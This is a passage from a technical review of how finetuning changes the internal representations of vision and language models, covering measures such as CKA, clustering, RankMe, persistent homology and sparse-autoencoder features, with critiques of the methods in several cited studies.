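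ER stands for effective robustness. It is a measure of accuracy, not of geometry. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy on sketches, unusual photographs and other shifted versions of the ImageNet task, and the size of the loss is quite predictable. ER is the amount by which a model's accuracy on these shifted sets exceeds the prediction:

$$\mathrm{ER}=A_{\text{shifted}}-\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\bigl(0.76\,\operatorname{logit}(A_{\text{ImageNet}})-1.49\bigr)$$

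Here *A* is accuracy, logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and the two constants come from a line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ordinary classifiers.

ER can halve without any loss of accuracy on the shifted images. The ER values in this table were calculated for this report from the rounded accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues give for three of their models.

| Model and pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted sets | ER, in points |
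|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 68% to 81% | 60% to 55% | 31 to 15 |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | 60% to 76% | 48% to 48% | 25 to 13 |
| ResNet50, YFCC-15M | 32% to 69% | 18% to 30% | 7 to 1 |

In the second row, accuracy on the shifted sets didn't change. ER fell because the finetuned model was better on ImageNet, which raised the accuracy the formula predicted for the shifted sets. In the third row, the finetuned model was much better on the shifted sets and still lost most of its ER. The drop in CKA is therefore not a sign that finetuning destroyed half of what the models could do on unusual images. Crabbé and colleagues used CKA only to decide which layer to study, and focused on the last one because of the drop.

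Many of the original models had a few neurons with activations far above the rest, and finetuning reduced the gap. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is about 3 when no neuron stands out. In CoCa, a related family of models, kurtosis fell from 12.0 to 3.6 in one model and from 15.5 to 4.6 in another. This could account for part of the drop in CKA, because CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance. But centering removes any part of an activation that is the same for every image, so the effect depends on how much these neurons vary between images.

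After finetuning, Crabbé and colleagues also detected fewer visual concepts, such as textures, objects and scenes, along the main directions that each model's classifier uses. The count fell from 674 to 530 in one CoCa model and from 747 to 629 in the other. This drop would be expected if finetuning on one set of classes weakens distinctions that those classes don't need. However, finetuning also changes the classifier's directions, so some of the missing concepts may still be detectable along other directions.

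### Early layers that change without lowering CKA

CKA usually shows that finetuning changes late layers more than early ones. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, found changes in the early layers that CKA missed. They studied invariances, meaning changes to an input image that leave a layer's representation of it almost the same, which is a different sense of the word from the one used for similarity measures.

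They tested how many of these a finetuned model shares with its base model as follows:

- Take 500 images. For each one, use optimization to find a different image that a given layer of the base model represents in almost the same way.
- Run both sets of images through the same layer of the finetuned model.
- Compute CKA between the two sets of representations. A score of 1 means that the finetuned layer cannot tell the two sets apart either.

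Forgetting is one minus this score. Swapping the two models gives a score for learning, which covers invariances that are new in the finetuned model.

The main experiment used a 12-layer vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned to classify CIFAR-10. In the first layers, CKA between the base and finetuned models was almost 1, but forgetting and learning were moderate. Forgetting and learning both fell until about layer 5, then rose to slightly above their starting levels. So finetuning had changed which images the early layers treated as equivalent, but those layers still arranged the ordinary test images much as before.

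These results are compatible because they come from different inputs. CKA on ordinary images can only detect changes that affect how the network represents those images. The optimization tailors the artificial images to the base model's exact weights, so even a small change in the weights may be enough to separate their representations from those of the originals. Some of the forgetting may therefore reflect this sensitivity more than adaptation to the new task.

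Which base model appeared to change more also depended on the measure. When models were finetuned on CIFAR-10, CKA fell further for the base model trained on ImageNet than for the one trained on CIFAR-100, but forgetting and learning in the later layers were lower for the ImageNet model.

Merlin and colleagues also report that invariances moved toward earlier layers. The invariances of base layers 6 to 12 matched layers 4 to 8 of the finetuned classifier better than they matched their original layers. The improvement was at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this finding is weaker than the one about early layers.

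### Fewer clusters in finetuned text models

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) is the most detailed study of labeled clusters for text. It covers five BERT models, from BERT-tiny, with 2 layers of 128 neurons, to BERT-base, with 12 layers of 768. Zhou and Srikumar finetuned each model separately on five tasks: labeling words by part of speech, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, two ways of labeling the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types.

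They then used DirectProbe to count how many separate clusters the labels form. The results for the last layer of BERT-tiny were:

| Task | Clusters, base model | Clusters, finetuned | Probe accuracy, base model | Probe accuracy, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Preposition function | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
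| Preposition role | 46 | 46 | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| Question type | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

Finetuning merged scattered groups with the same label into one cluster, or close to one. But the size of this change did not predict the gain in accuracy well. For parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by a factor of almost 200, while accuracy rose by less than 1 percentage point. For preposition roles, the number of clusters stayed the same and accuracy rose by about 2 points. The probes were small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries, so scattered clusters may not have reduced their accuracy much. The simpler arrangement would probably have helped a linear probe more.

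On the four word-level tasks, BERT-base already had one cluster per label before finetuning, so flat boundaries could separate the labels. Finetuning still increased the distance from every label to its nearest neighbor, although some of these distances fell temporarily during training.

Zhou and Srikumar find this surprising, because the model could have solved the tasks without changing its representations. Neural collapse makes it less surprising, since wider gaps between classes allow more confident predictions and a lower loss.

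The distances DirectProbe measures also rise when all the activations grow. Zhou and Srikumar found that the centroids moved in different directions and by different amounts, so rescaling may explain part of the increase but not all of it.

### The same labels after three kinds of finetuning

If finetuning separates the labels it trains on, it might push the labels of another task together. Zhou and Srikumar tested this on the 40 labels for preposition function, using BERT-base and three finetuned versions of it.

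One version had learned the preposition functions themselves, and another had learned preposition roles, a closely related task. The third had learned parts of speech, which conflicts with the function task because it gives prepositions a single label, while the function task requires distinguishing them.

| Finetuned on | Labels farther from nearest neighbor | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
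|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | | | | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

This is direct evidence that finetuning on one task can reduce the separation that another task relies on. The models rank in the same order by accuracy as by distance, as Zhou and Srikumar predicted. This suggests that distance determines accuracy, but four models are too few to establish it.

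The changes in accuracy are also not proportional to the changes in distance. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the average distance increased by 5.29, but fell by 4.5 points when the distance decreased by 1.68. Extra distance may help little once the labels are well apart. Finetuning on parts of speech may also have removed information about prepositions in ways that the nearest-label distance only partly reflects.

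### Training inputs and new inputs

Finetuning can also make a model's geometry differ between the inputs it trained on and new ones. Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of labels, once for the training set and once for the test set, and correlated the two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean the labels have the same relative distances in both sets. The results below are for the last layer of BERT-small, which has 4 layers of 512 neurons.

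| Task | Correlation, base model | Correlation, finetuned | Probe accuracy, base model | Probe accuracy, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.96 | 0.72 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Grammatical relation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| Preposition function | 0.82 | 0.44 | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Preposition role | 0.84 | 0.54 | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The correlation fell on all four tasks. Differences between the two samples of text can't alone explain this, because both models saw the same samples. The lowest value, 0.44, came from the only case in the study where finetuning reduced accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar draw no strong conclusion from this one exception, and the drop to 0.54 on preposition roles came with no visible loss of accuracy.

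Distances measured on the training set partly reflect how the model has fitted those particular inputs, so a before-and-after comparison should use inputs that neither model has trained on. The ResNet50 is another example, since it collapsed its representations of the training images of cats and dogs but became less accurate on new images.

### "Largely preserved" or "starkly different"

Zhou and Srikumar conclude that finetuning "largely preserves" the arrangement of the base model. For the four word-level tasks, they correlated BERT-base's label distances before and after finetuning in each layer. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers.

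That reading is fairly generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variance in the new ones. In the lower layers, the labels moved much less and in nearly the same direction as each other, much as in a mean shift.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They finetuned three text models on twelve tasks and computed CKA between layers. They represented each text by the vector of a special token at its beginning, which the classifier uses to produce its answer.

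In two of the models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the base model. The later layers were largely unlike any layer of the base model but very similar to one another. They were also similar to the later layers of a second model finetuned from the same base model with a different random seed. In one 24-layer ALBERT model, the split between early and later layers came after about layer 10.

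Phang and colleagues reasoned that if the later layers are so alike, some of them must be unnecessary. They fed the output of earlier layers straight to the classifier, with no further training. A RoBERTa model finetuned to judge the tone of reviews was still 95.5% accurate without its top four layers, compared with 96.1% for the full model.

In the third model, ELECTRA, the later layers were instead mostly dissimilar from one another, and removing even one or two of them quickly reduced performance. So the pattern isn't a general feature of finetuned text models, even among models of similar size. Phang and colleagues suspect that ELECTRA differs because of its pretraining task.

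One reason the two conclusions can both be right is that the studies looked at different tokens. Zhou and Srikumar computed their correlations on the vectors of ordinary words, leaving out the one task that used the special token because its labels were not linearly separable. The special token's vector has to encode the answer for the whole text, so finetuning probably reorganizes it more.

The number of labels also matters. Many of Phang and colleagues' tasks had only two labels, so there was only one distance between labels and no relative distances to preserve. If the later layers collapse the texts into two equally large groups, CKA with the base model can be very low. Davari and colleagues' theorem gives a CKA of 0.10 if the base model has an effective dimension of 25 and 2% of its variance lies between the groups.

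Collapse would also explain the other similarities. Any two layers that reduce the same texts to the same two points have a CKA of 1, whether the layers are in one model or in two trained with different seeds. Phang and colleagues didn't measure separation, so this is a conjecture, but it accounts for all three of their observations about RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Finally, the two measures respond to different parts of the arrangement. Suppose a layer of 768 neurons has 17 labels whose centroids vary along 10 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Within each label, there is also a variance of 1 in all 768 directions. If finetuning removes the variation within labels and leaves the centroids where they were, the correlation between the old and new centroid distances is exactly 1. CKA is

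$$\frac{\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{10\cdot 2^2+758\cdot 1^2}}\approx 0.11$$

The positions of the labels would then be perfectly preserved, even though the arrangement of individual inputs would be almost entirely different. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that they ignored the structure inside each cluster, which holds most of the variance in this example. Computing both measures on the same tokens and layers of one model would show how much of the disagreement this omission explains.

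## Finetuned language models compared with their base models

A generative language model continues a text one token at a time, and its training data usually has no class labels. Most studies that compare these models before and after finetuning therefore use measures that don't need labels. The models studied range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters (weights), and most have between 1 and 8 billion.

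### CKA layer by layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) finetuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, for each of more than 60 language tasks. They ran the base model and each copy on the inputs for that copy's task, and compared their last-token vectors using linear CKA. CKA was high in the early layers and generally fell with depth, as it did in most of the finetuned text classifiers.

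From the middle layers on, CKA also varied widely between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment, paraphrase detection and commonsense questions, but was low for translation, summarization, reading comprehension and turning structured data into text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining already encodes the tasks with high CKA well and the others less well.

That is plausible, but CKA is weak evidence for it. A high score means the directions with the most variance stayed much the same, but a task may depend on other directions. Ordinary CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs, so some of the variation between tasks may come from the datasets' different sizes.

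They also finetuned one copy on all the tasks together and compared it with the single-task copies. By CKA, the multi-task copy was almost identical to the single-task copies in layers 10 to 15 and fairly similar to them from there to the last layer. In layers 1 to 9, however, it was less similar to many of the single-task copies than the base model was. They suggest that training on many tasks pushes the early layers toward more general representations.

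All of these copies used rank-8 LoRA, so the study can't show how CKA depends on the adapter's rank. In principle, the rank of an update does little to determine CKA. Multiplying one neuron's activity by 10 lowered CKA to 0.20 in the two-cluster model, and a rank-1 update can do this by changing one row of a weight matrix. A full-rank update could rotate the whole layer and leave CKA at 1.

Good performance on a new task doesn't require a high rank either. *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2025) trained only narrow slices of each weight matrix, and training slices one row or column wide often matched the accuracy of full finetuning. But this result doesn't show how far the representations moved.

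### More change without more benefit

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained copies of Llama-3-8B further on ordinary text with some words replaced by related ones. The replaced words were, for example, nouns for one copy and verbs for another. The replacements came either from a language model that read the whole sentence or from a dictionary, which could replace "coach" in a sentence about sports with a word for a vehicle. As a control, they trained other copies on the original sentences, repeated the same number of times.

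The table gives CKA with the base model at the final layer, for replacements with broader terms.

| Training text | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, repeated | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Replacements that fit the context | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Replacements from a dictionary | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.728 |

Averaged over the three rows, CKA is lowest when all three kinds of word are targeted (0.743) and highest for verbs (0.810). Iyer and Shani attribute this difference to the part of speech, but it is about two thirds as large in the controls, which contain no replacements. Much of it probably comes from which sentences the copies were trained on, or how often. Further training on unchanged text also accounts for most of the drop in CKA from 1.

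The verb copies stayed closest to the base model, but after further finetuning on seven classification tasks, they had the best average accuracy in six of eight settings. A researcher choosing between these copies by CKA score would have had little reason to prefer a high or a low one.

### Predicting which layers finetuning will affect

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict the effect of finetuning from the model as it was beforehand:

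- Before finetuning, compute each layer's average CKA with its neighbors. A low value means that the representation changes quickly at that depth.
- Finetune the model, then put the original weights back in a few neighboring layers at a time.
- Record the test loss after each swap. A high loss means that the finetuned model depends heavily on what those layers learned.

If the prediction works, layers with low CKA should have a high loss after the swap, so the rank correlation between CKA and loss should be negative. The correlation ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across five datasets and five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, all of which had already had some chat or instruction training. In the purely pretrained Llama-2-7B, it was between −0.31 and 0.15, so the method has little predictive value for that model.

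The high correlations are less conclusive than they look because both quantities are computed over overlapping groups of neighboring layers, so a model with about 30 layers provides far fewer than 30 independent data points. Depth may also explain part of the result. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15, so a simple rule that favored the earlier half of the network might do nearly as well.

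The prediction seems to depend on a few directions. Liu and colleagues used CCA to compare the leading principal components of neighboring layers. With the top three components, the result closely followed the CKA curve in most cases, but with the top ten the pattern disappeared. This is expected of a measure like CKA, which gives most of its weight to high-variance directions.

The important layers lie in the middle, but Zhao and colleagues found the lowest CKA near the end. The results differ because the two studies measured different things. The representation at layer 30 reflects changes to the weights of every layer before it, so CKA can be low there even if layer 30 itself learned almost nothing. Swapping weights back is a better way to find where the learning took place.

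### Similar activations, different features

Cosine similarity is simpler than CKA. It compares each input's vector before and after finetuning, and ignores how different inputs' vectors are positioned relative to one another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that cosine similarity stayed very high even when another measure fell steeply.

The other measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognizable thing, such as legal disclaimers or Python code. The encoder calculates the strength of each feature and sets it to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature. The decoder then multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds the results to get the approximation.

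Chopra finetuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers of 1,152 neurons, separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving math word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools in a fixed format. Each task had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, except tool calling, which had 50 and 13.

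Chopra used frozen autoencoders from a public collection that Google had trained on the model's activations before this finetuning. The table shows the results at the end of training for the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features. Each cell lists the cosine similarity of the activations, then that of the feature strengths.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
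| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

(For MultiNLI at layer 22, the paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557.)

Chopra interprets the high activation similarity as apparent stability that hides a large change in features. But the activations also changed noticeably, since a cosine similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. If a vector turns that far without changing length, the difference between the old and new vectors is 28% of that length.

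The activations were also not centered. If nine tenths of each vector's squared length came from a component that is the same for every token and that finetuning doesn't change, the remaining tenth would need a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to give 0.96 overall (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). In that case, centering the activations would reveal most of the change without an autoencoder.

The autoencoder may in turn make small changes look large. Suppose two features each have a strength of 1.01 and a threshold of 1, and finetuning lowers one of them to 0.99. The encoder sets that feature to zero, so the cosine similarity of the feature strengths falls to 0.71, even though the feature weakened by only 2% before the threshold was applied. A dictionary with over 200 times as many features as neurons must also contain many similar directions, so a slight turn of the activation vector could replace one active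 feature with a near-duplicate.

Another problem is that the autoencoder learned only from activations before finetuning. As Chopra argues, any change in its output must come from the model because the autoencoder is frozen, but this doesn't establish how large the model's change was. Chopra doesn't report a control that adds random vectors of the same length as the real changes to the original activations. If the feature similarity also fell to about 0.56 in that test, the low score would mostly reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity.

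There is some evidence that feature similarity does more than magnify differences in activation similarity. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did (similarity of 0.976 against 0.980), but it changed the features much less (0.873 against 0.707). This is suggestive at best, because tool calling had only 13 test examples. The safest conclusion is that finetuning changed which features were active and how strongly, but 0.557 does not measure how much of the layer's content changed.

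Another of Chopra's claims, that safety training has an unusually strong effect on early layers, is poorly supported. It is based on a count of 30 changed features at layer 7 for WildJailbreak and only 10 at layer 22. But the method selects the ten most affected features for each direction of change that it flags as unusual. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts had to be 30 and 10. The feature similarities in the table instead show a much larger change at layer 22.

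### Does CKA catch what cosine similarity misses?

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* notes that rotating the whole representation space can lower cosine similarity while leaving CKA unchanged.

In the example of the four film reviews, doubling the width of the square turns each review's vector by 18.4 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the original vector is 0.95. Rotating the square by 18.4 degrees gives the same cosine similarity for every review. CKA distinguishes the two changes, because it is 0.86 for the stretch and 1 for the rotation.

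The experiments used GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers finetuned each model on clean data for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, then repeated this with errors in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data. The errors were wrong answers, typos or grammatical mistakes. They used CKA to compare the model finetuned on clean data with the one finetuned on noisy data, so these results don't show how far either model had moved from the base model.

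Wrong answers lowered accuracy the most. Flipping 40% of the sentiment labels reduced it from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2. Wrong answers also generally lowered CKA the most, mainly in later layers. Typing and grammatical mistakes had little effect on accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Representations differed somewhat even for inputs to which both models gave the same answer.

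However, the study also computed cosine similarity after centering, and the results followed the same pattern as CKA. The study therefore gives a good reason to use CKA, but it doesn't show that CKA found anything centered cosine similarity missed. Chopra's result may depend partly on the lack of centering. Computing CKA and centered cosine similarity on Chopra's activations would test whether either measure misses the change.

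### Counting directions with RankMe

CKA compares two arrangements of the same inputs, but it can't show whether finetuning spread the variance over more directions or concentrated it in fewer. To measure this, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used two statistics, each computed on one model at a time from the variances along the principal components.

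RankMe is a type of effective dimension. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along component *i*, then

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

RankMe equals *k* if *k* directions share the variance equally, as does the participation ratio, the effective dimension in the formulas for CKA. But RankMe gives more weight to directions with little variance. If one direction holds half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, RankMe is 20 and the participation ratio is about 4.

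The eigenvalue decay exponent, α, describes how quickly the variances fall off, with the variance along component *i* roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. When α is larger, fewer directions carry most of the variance, so α usually rises when RankMe falls.

The same study shows why small directions matter. The researchers removed principal components from the representations and tested the models on multiple-choice science questions.

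| Model | All components | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

Removing the ten largest components barely affected accuracy, but keeping only those ten destroyed it. CKA would probably have rated the second change as smaller. For example, if the variances of 1,000 components fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, CKA with the original would be 0.97 for the version with only the top ten and 0.24 for the version without them.

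### Expansion and compression during finetuning

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of finetuning. Supervised finetuning taught it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization then trained it on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, such as whether a math result was correct.

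RankMe rose steadily during supervised finetuning and then preference finetuning, which expanded the representation. It fell during the third stage, reinforcement learning, which compressed the representation.

As the representations became more compressed, the model's answers became less varied. On a set of competition math problems, the model was more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts after reinforcement learning than before. With 256 attempts, the earlier version did better, presumably because it explored a wider range of solutions. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective dimension helps this kind of search, but they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

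The evidence comes from a single sequence of training stages, each of which used different data and started from the model the previous stage produced. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a training method from the effects of its data and its place in the sequence. Running reinforcement learning directly after supervised finetuning, or on the base model, would help separate the effect of the method from that of its place in the sequence.

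Results from Zhao and colleagues independently support the expansion. They counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in Llama 2 7B. From about layer 10 on, the copy finetuned on all tasks needed more components than the base model. They also used supervised finetuning, but with LoRA and a different model.

Expansion can happen without the model using any new directions. In the example with one large direction and 100 small ones, halving the standard deviation of the large direction raises RankMe from 20 to 66, even though the other 100 don't change. In some of the CLIP models that Crabbé and colleagues studied, finetuning reduced the very high activity of a few neurons. A similar change in a language model could raise RankMe without adding any information, so looking at the variances themselves is better than looking at RankMe alone.

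### Pieces and loops

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by connecting every pair no more than a distance ε apart and slowly increasing ε. At first every point is a separate piece. As ε grows, pieces merge, and chains of points may close into loops that later fill in. The method records the values of ε at which each piece or loop appears and disappears.

In the base model, the four film reviews sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. At ε = 2, the sides connect all four reviews in a single loop. At ε = 2.83, the diagonals connect and the loop fills in. Finetuning doubles the square's width, so the reviews first join in two pairs at ε = 2. The loop appears only at ε = 4 and fills in at ε = 4.47.

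Rotations and mean shifts do not change these values. Persistent homology also ignores which point is which, so its result would not change if four clusters swapped places and the overall shape stayed the same, but the CKA value would.

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, applied this method to TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. They used LoRA to finetune each model on conversations chosen to make it more helpful, less harmful or both. At regular intervals during finetuning, they ran the same 750 prompts through the model and recorded the last token's vector in five layers.

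The shape of the cloud changed most at the beginning of training, when the rate of change rose to a peak and then fell quickly. Three of the models showed the same pattern when they were trained again with different seeds. All three training goals moved the shape in a similar direction, and the harmlessness goal generally moved it farthest.

Finetuning changed the representations of TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral without visibly affecting how often they refused harmful prompts, which stayed at about 2–3% throughout. In Phi-3, the only model with earlier instruction training, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training goal.

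Malhotra and colleagues also measured the models' behavior by the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens, and these did change during finetuning. The change in shape peaked at the same time as the change in these probabilities, or slightly earlier. A refusal rate changes only when some answers switch between refusing and complying, so it would not show a smaller shift in behavior.

Simpler measures also detected the early burst. The movement of the cloud's center, its total variance and the average distance between points all peaked at the start, then returned to their usual levels while the loops continued to change. This suggests that persistent homology detects changes the simpler measures miss, although a measure based on a few loops among 750 points may also respond to small movements that don't affect how the model works.

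### The training topic in the average difference

The measures above mostly discard the average change across inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much information that average can contain. The study covers 33 narrowly finetuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six learned to give harmful advice, and six learned to play a guessing game about a secret word. The last learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

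The method needs no access to the finetuning data:

- Take 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the finetuning.
- Run the first five tokens of each through both models and record the activations in the middle layer.
- At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's vector from the finetuned model's and average the result over all the texts.

The researchers interpreted the average difference in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model output the token a vector resembles, and they added it to the finetuned model's activations as it generated text. For the model trained on false baking facts, the top tokens included "Culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice, it gave investment tips in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

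They also gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It was more than twice as good as versions that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

The average difference is a mean shift, so CKA and the separation ratio can't detect it, however large it is. It doesn't affect RankMe or persistent homology either, and Chopra subtracts it before searching for the main directions of change.

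(This assumes that every row of the matrix comes from the same position. If a researcher mixes tokens from different positions and the average difference varies between them, centering removes only part of it.)

Uncentered cosine similarity changes when the mean shifts, but the change may be very small. A shift a tenth as long as a typical activation vector and at right angles to it leaves the cosine similarity at 0.995. Chopra's activation similarities at layer 7 were between 0.996 and 0.999, so the activations could have shifted consistently by nearly that much.

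Such a clear trace may be specific to narrow finetuning. The researchers suspect overfitting, since each model's training examples all shared a theme and a constant shift toward it would help with every example. Removing the shift made the finetuned models worse on their training topic but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removed the trace, though sometimes the model also learned the intended content less well. The researchers therefore warn that these models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader finetuning, such as chat training.

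## Clusters inside finetuned language models

Unlike a classifier, a generative language model has no fixed set of classes, so the researcher has to choose how to group its inputs. A multiple-choice question about anatomy with the answer B could be grouped with other anatomy questions, with other questions whose answer is B, or with multiple-choice questions in general. This choice limits what a study can find. In the toy film-review example, the same stretch improved the separation by tone and worsened it by length, and something similar happens in large models.

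### Prompting and finetuning on the same questions

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares finetuning with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They finetuned each model with LoRA until it was about as accurate without examples as the base model was with five, so differences in geometry should not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

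An algorithm found the clusters without using any labels. It looks for density peaks, which are regions where the last-token vectors lie closer together than in their surroundings:

- Estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which neighboring points really vary.
- Estimate the density around each point from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbor.
- Treat every local maximum of the density as a possible cluster, and assign the points around it to that cluster.
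- Merge two clusters if the density at the highest point of the border between them is not significantly lower than at the peaks.

The intrinsic dimension matters because a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power of the dimension. If one point's 16th neighbor is 1% farther away than another's, the estimated densities differ by 17% in 16 dimensions and by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096.

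Doimo and colleagues then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the subjects and with the answer letters. The index measures how often two questions are grouped together in both the clusters and the labels, or separated in both, corrected for chance. A perfect match scores 1 and random clusters score about 0. The table gives the highest subject score of any layer and the approximate answer score in the later layers.

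| Model | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

Prompting with examples organized the early layers by subject. In layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. Without examples, the subject score stayed below 0.27, and the early layers of the finetuned model looked much like those of the base model without examples. Finetuning made the answers more distinct in the second half of the network, where four or five large clusters formed. In the two smaller models, prompting barely organized the early layers by subject.

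Llama 3 8B's answer score of 0.25 may be close to the highest it could reach, although it looks low. Suppose the labels are the correct letters and a model sorts the questions perfectly by the letter it is about to choose. If it answers a fraction *a* correctly and spreads its errors evenly, its score would be ((4*a* − 1)/3)². The finetuned models were 65%, 78.5% and 62% accurate, which gives limits of 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24.

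The prompted models were about as accurate as the finetuned ones, so their low scores don't mean that the answers were missing from the late layers. Doimo and colleagues point out that questions can lie on the correct side of a boundary but so close to it that no gap appears. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the same limitation. The density-peak method needs a sparse region between clusters, whereas a linear probe can separate labels even where the density is uniform. Finetuning therefore made the answer groups more distinct, but it didn't necessarily add information about the answers. A linear probe, however, can't find a grouping that nobody has labeled.

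The subject clusters may come from shared prompt text rather than from an understanding of the topic. The examples in the prompt appear to come from the same subject as the question, so two anatomy questions would share most of their prompt, and their vectors might be similar for that reason alone. Taking the examples from a randomly chosen subject would help separate the two explanations.

The density estimates are also least reliable where the model changes most. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that the estimates work in up to 15 to 20 dimensions. In the middle of Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 14 for the base model, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after finetuning. But a simpler measure supports the finding that finetuning mostly affected the later layers. The share of a question's nearest neighbors that were the same as in the base model fell from about 50% to 30% between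 layers 13 and 17.

Prompting and finetuning produced much more similar late layers in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model, so the contrast may be a feature of smaller or less accurate models. No replication in newer or larger models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Prompting can also shape the clusters in a finetuned model. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that clustering by attribute type in a small finetuned transformer grew stronger as the prompt contained more examples, then leveled off.

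### Broad and narrow groups of tasks

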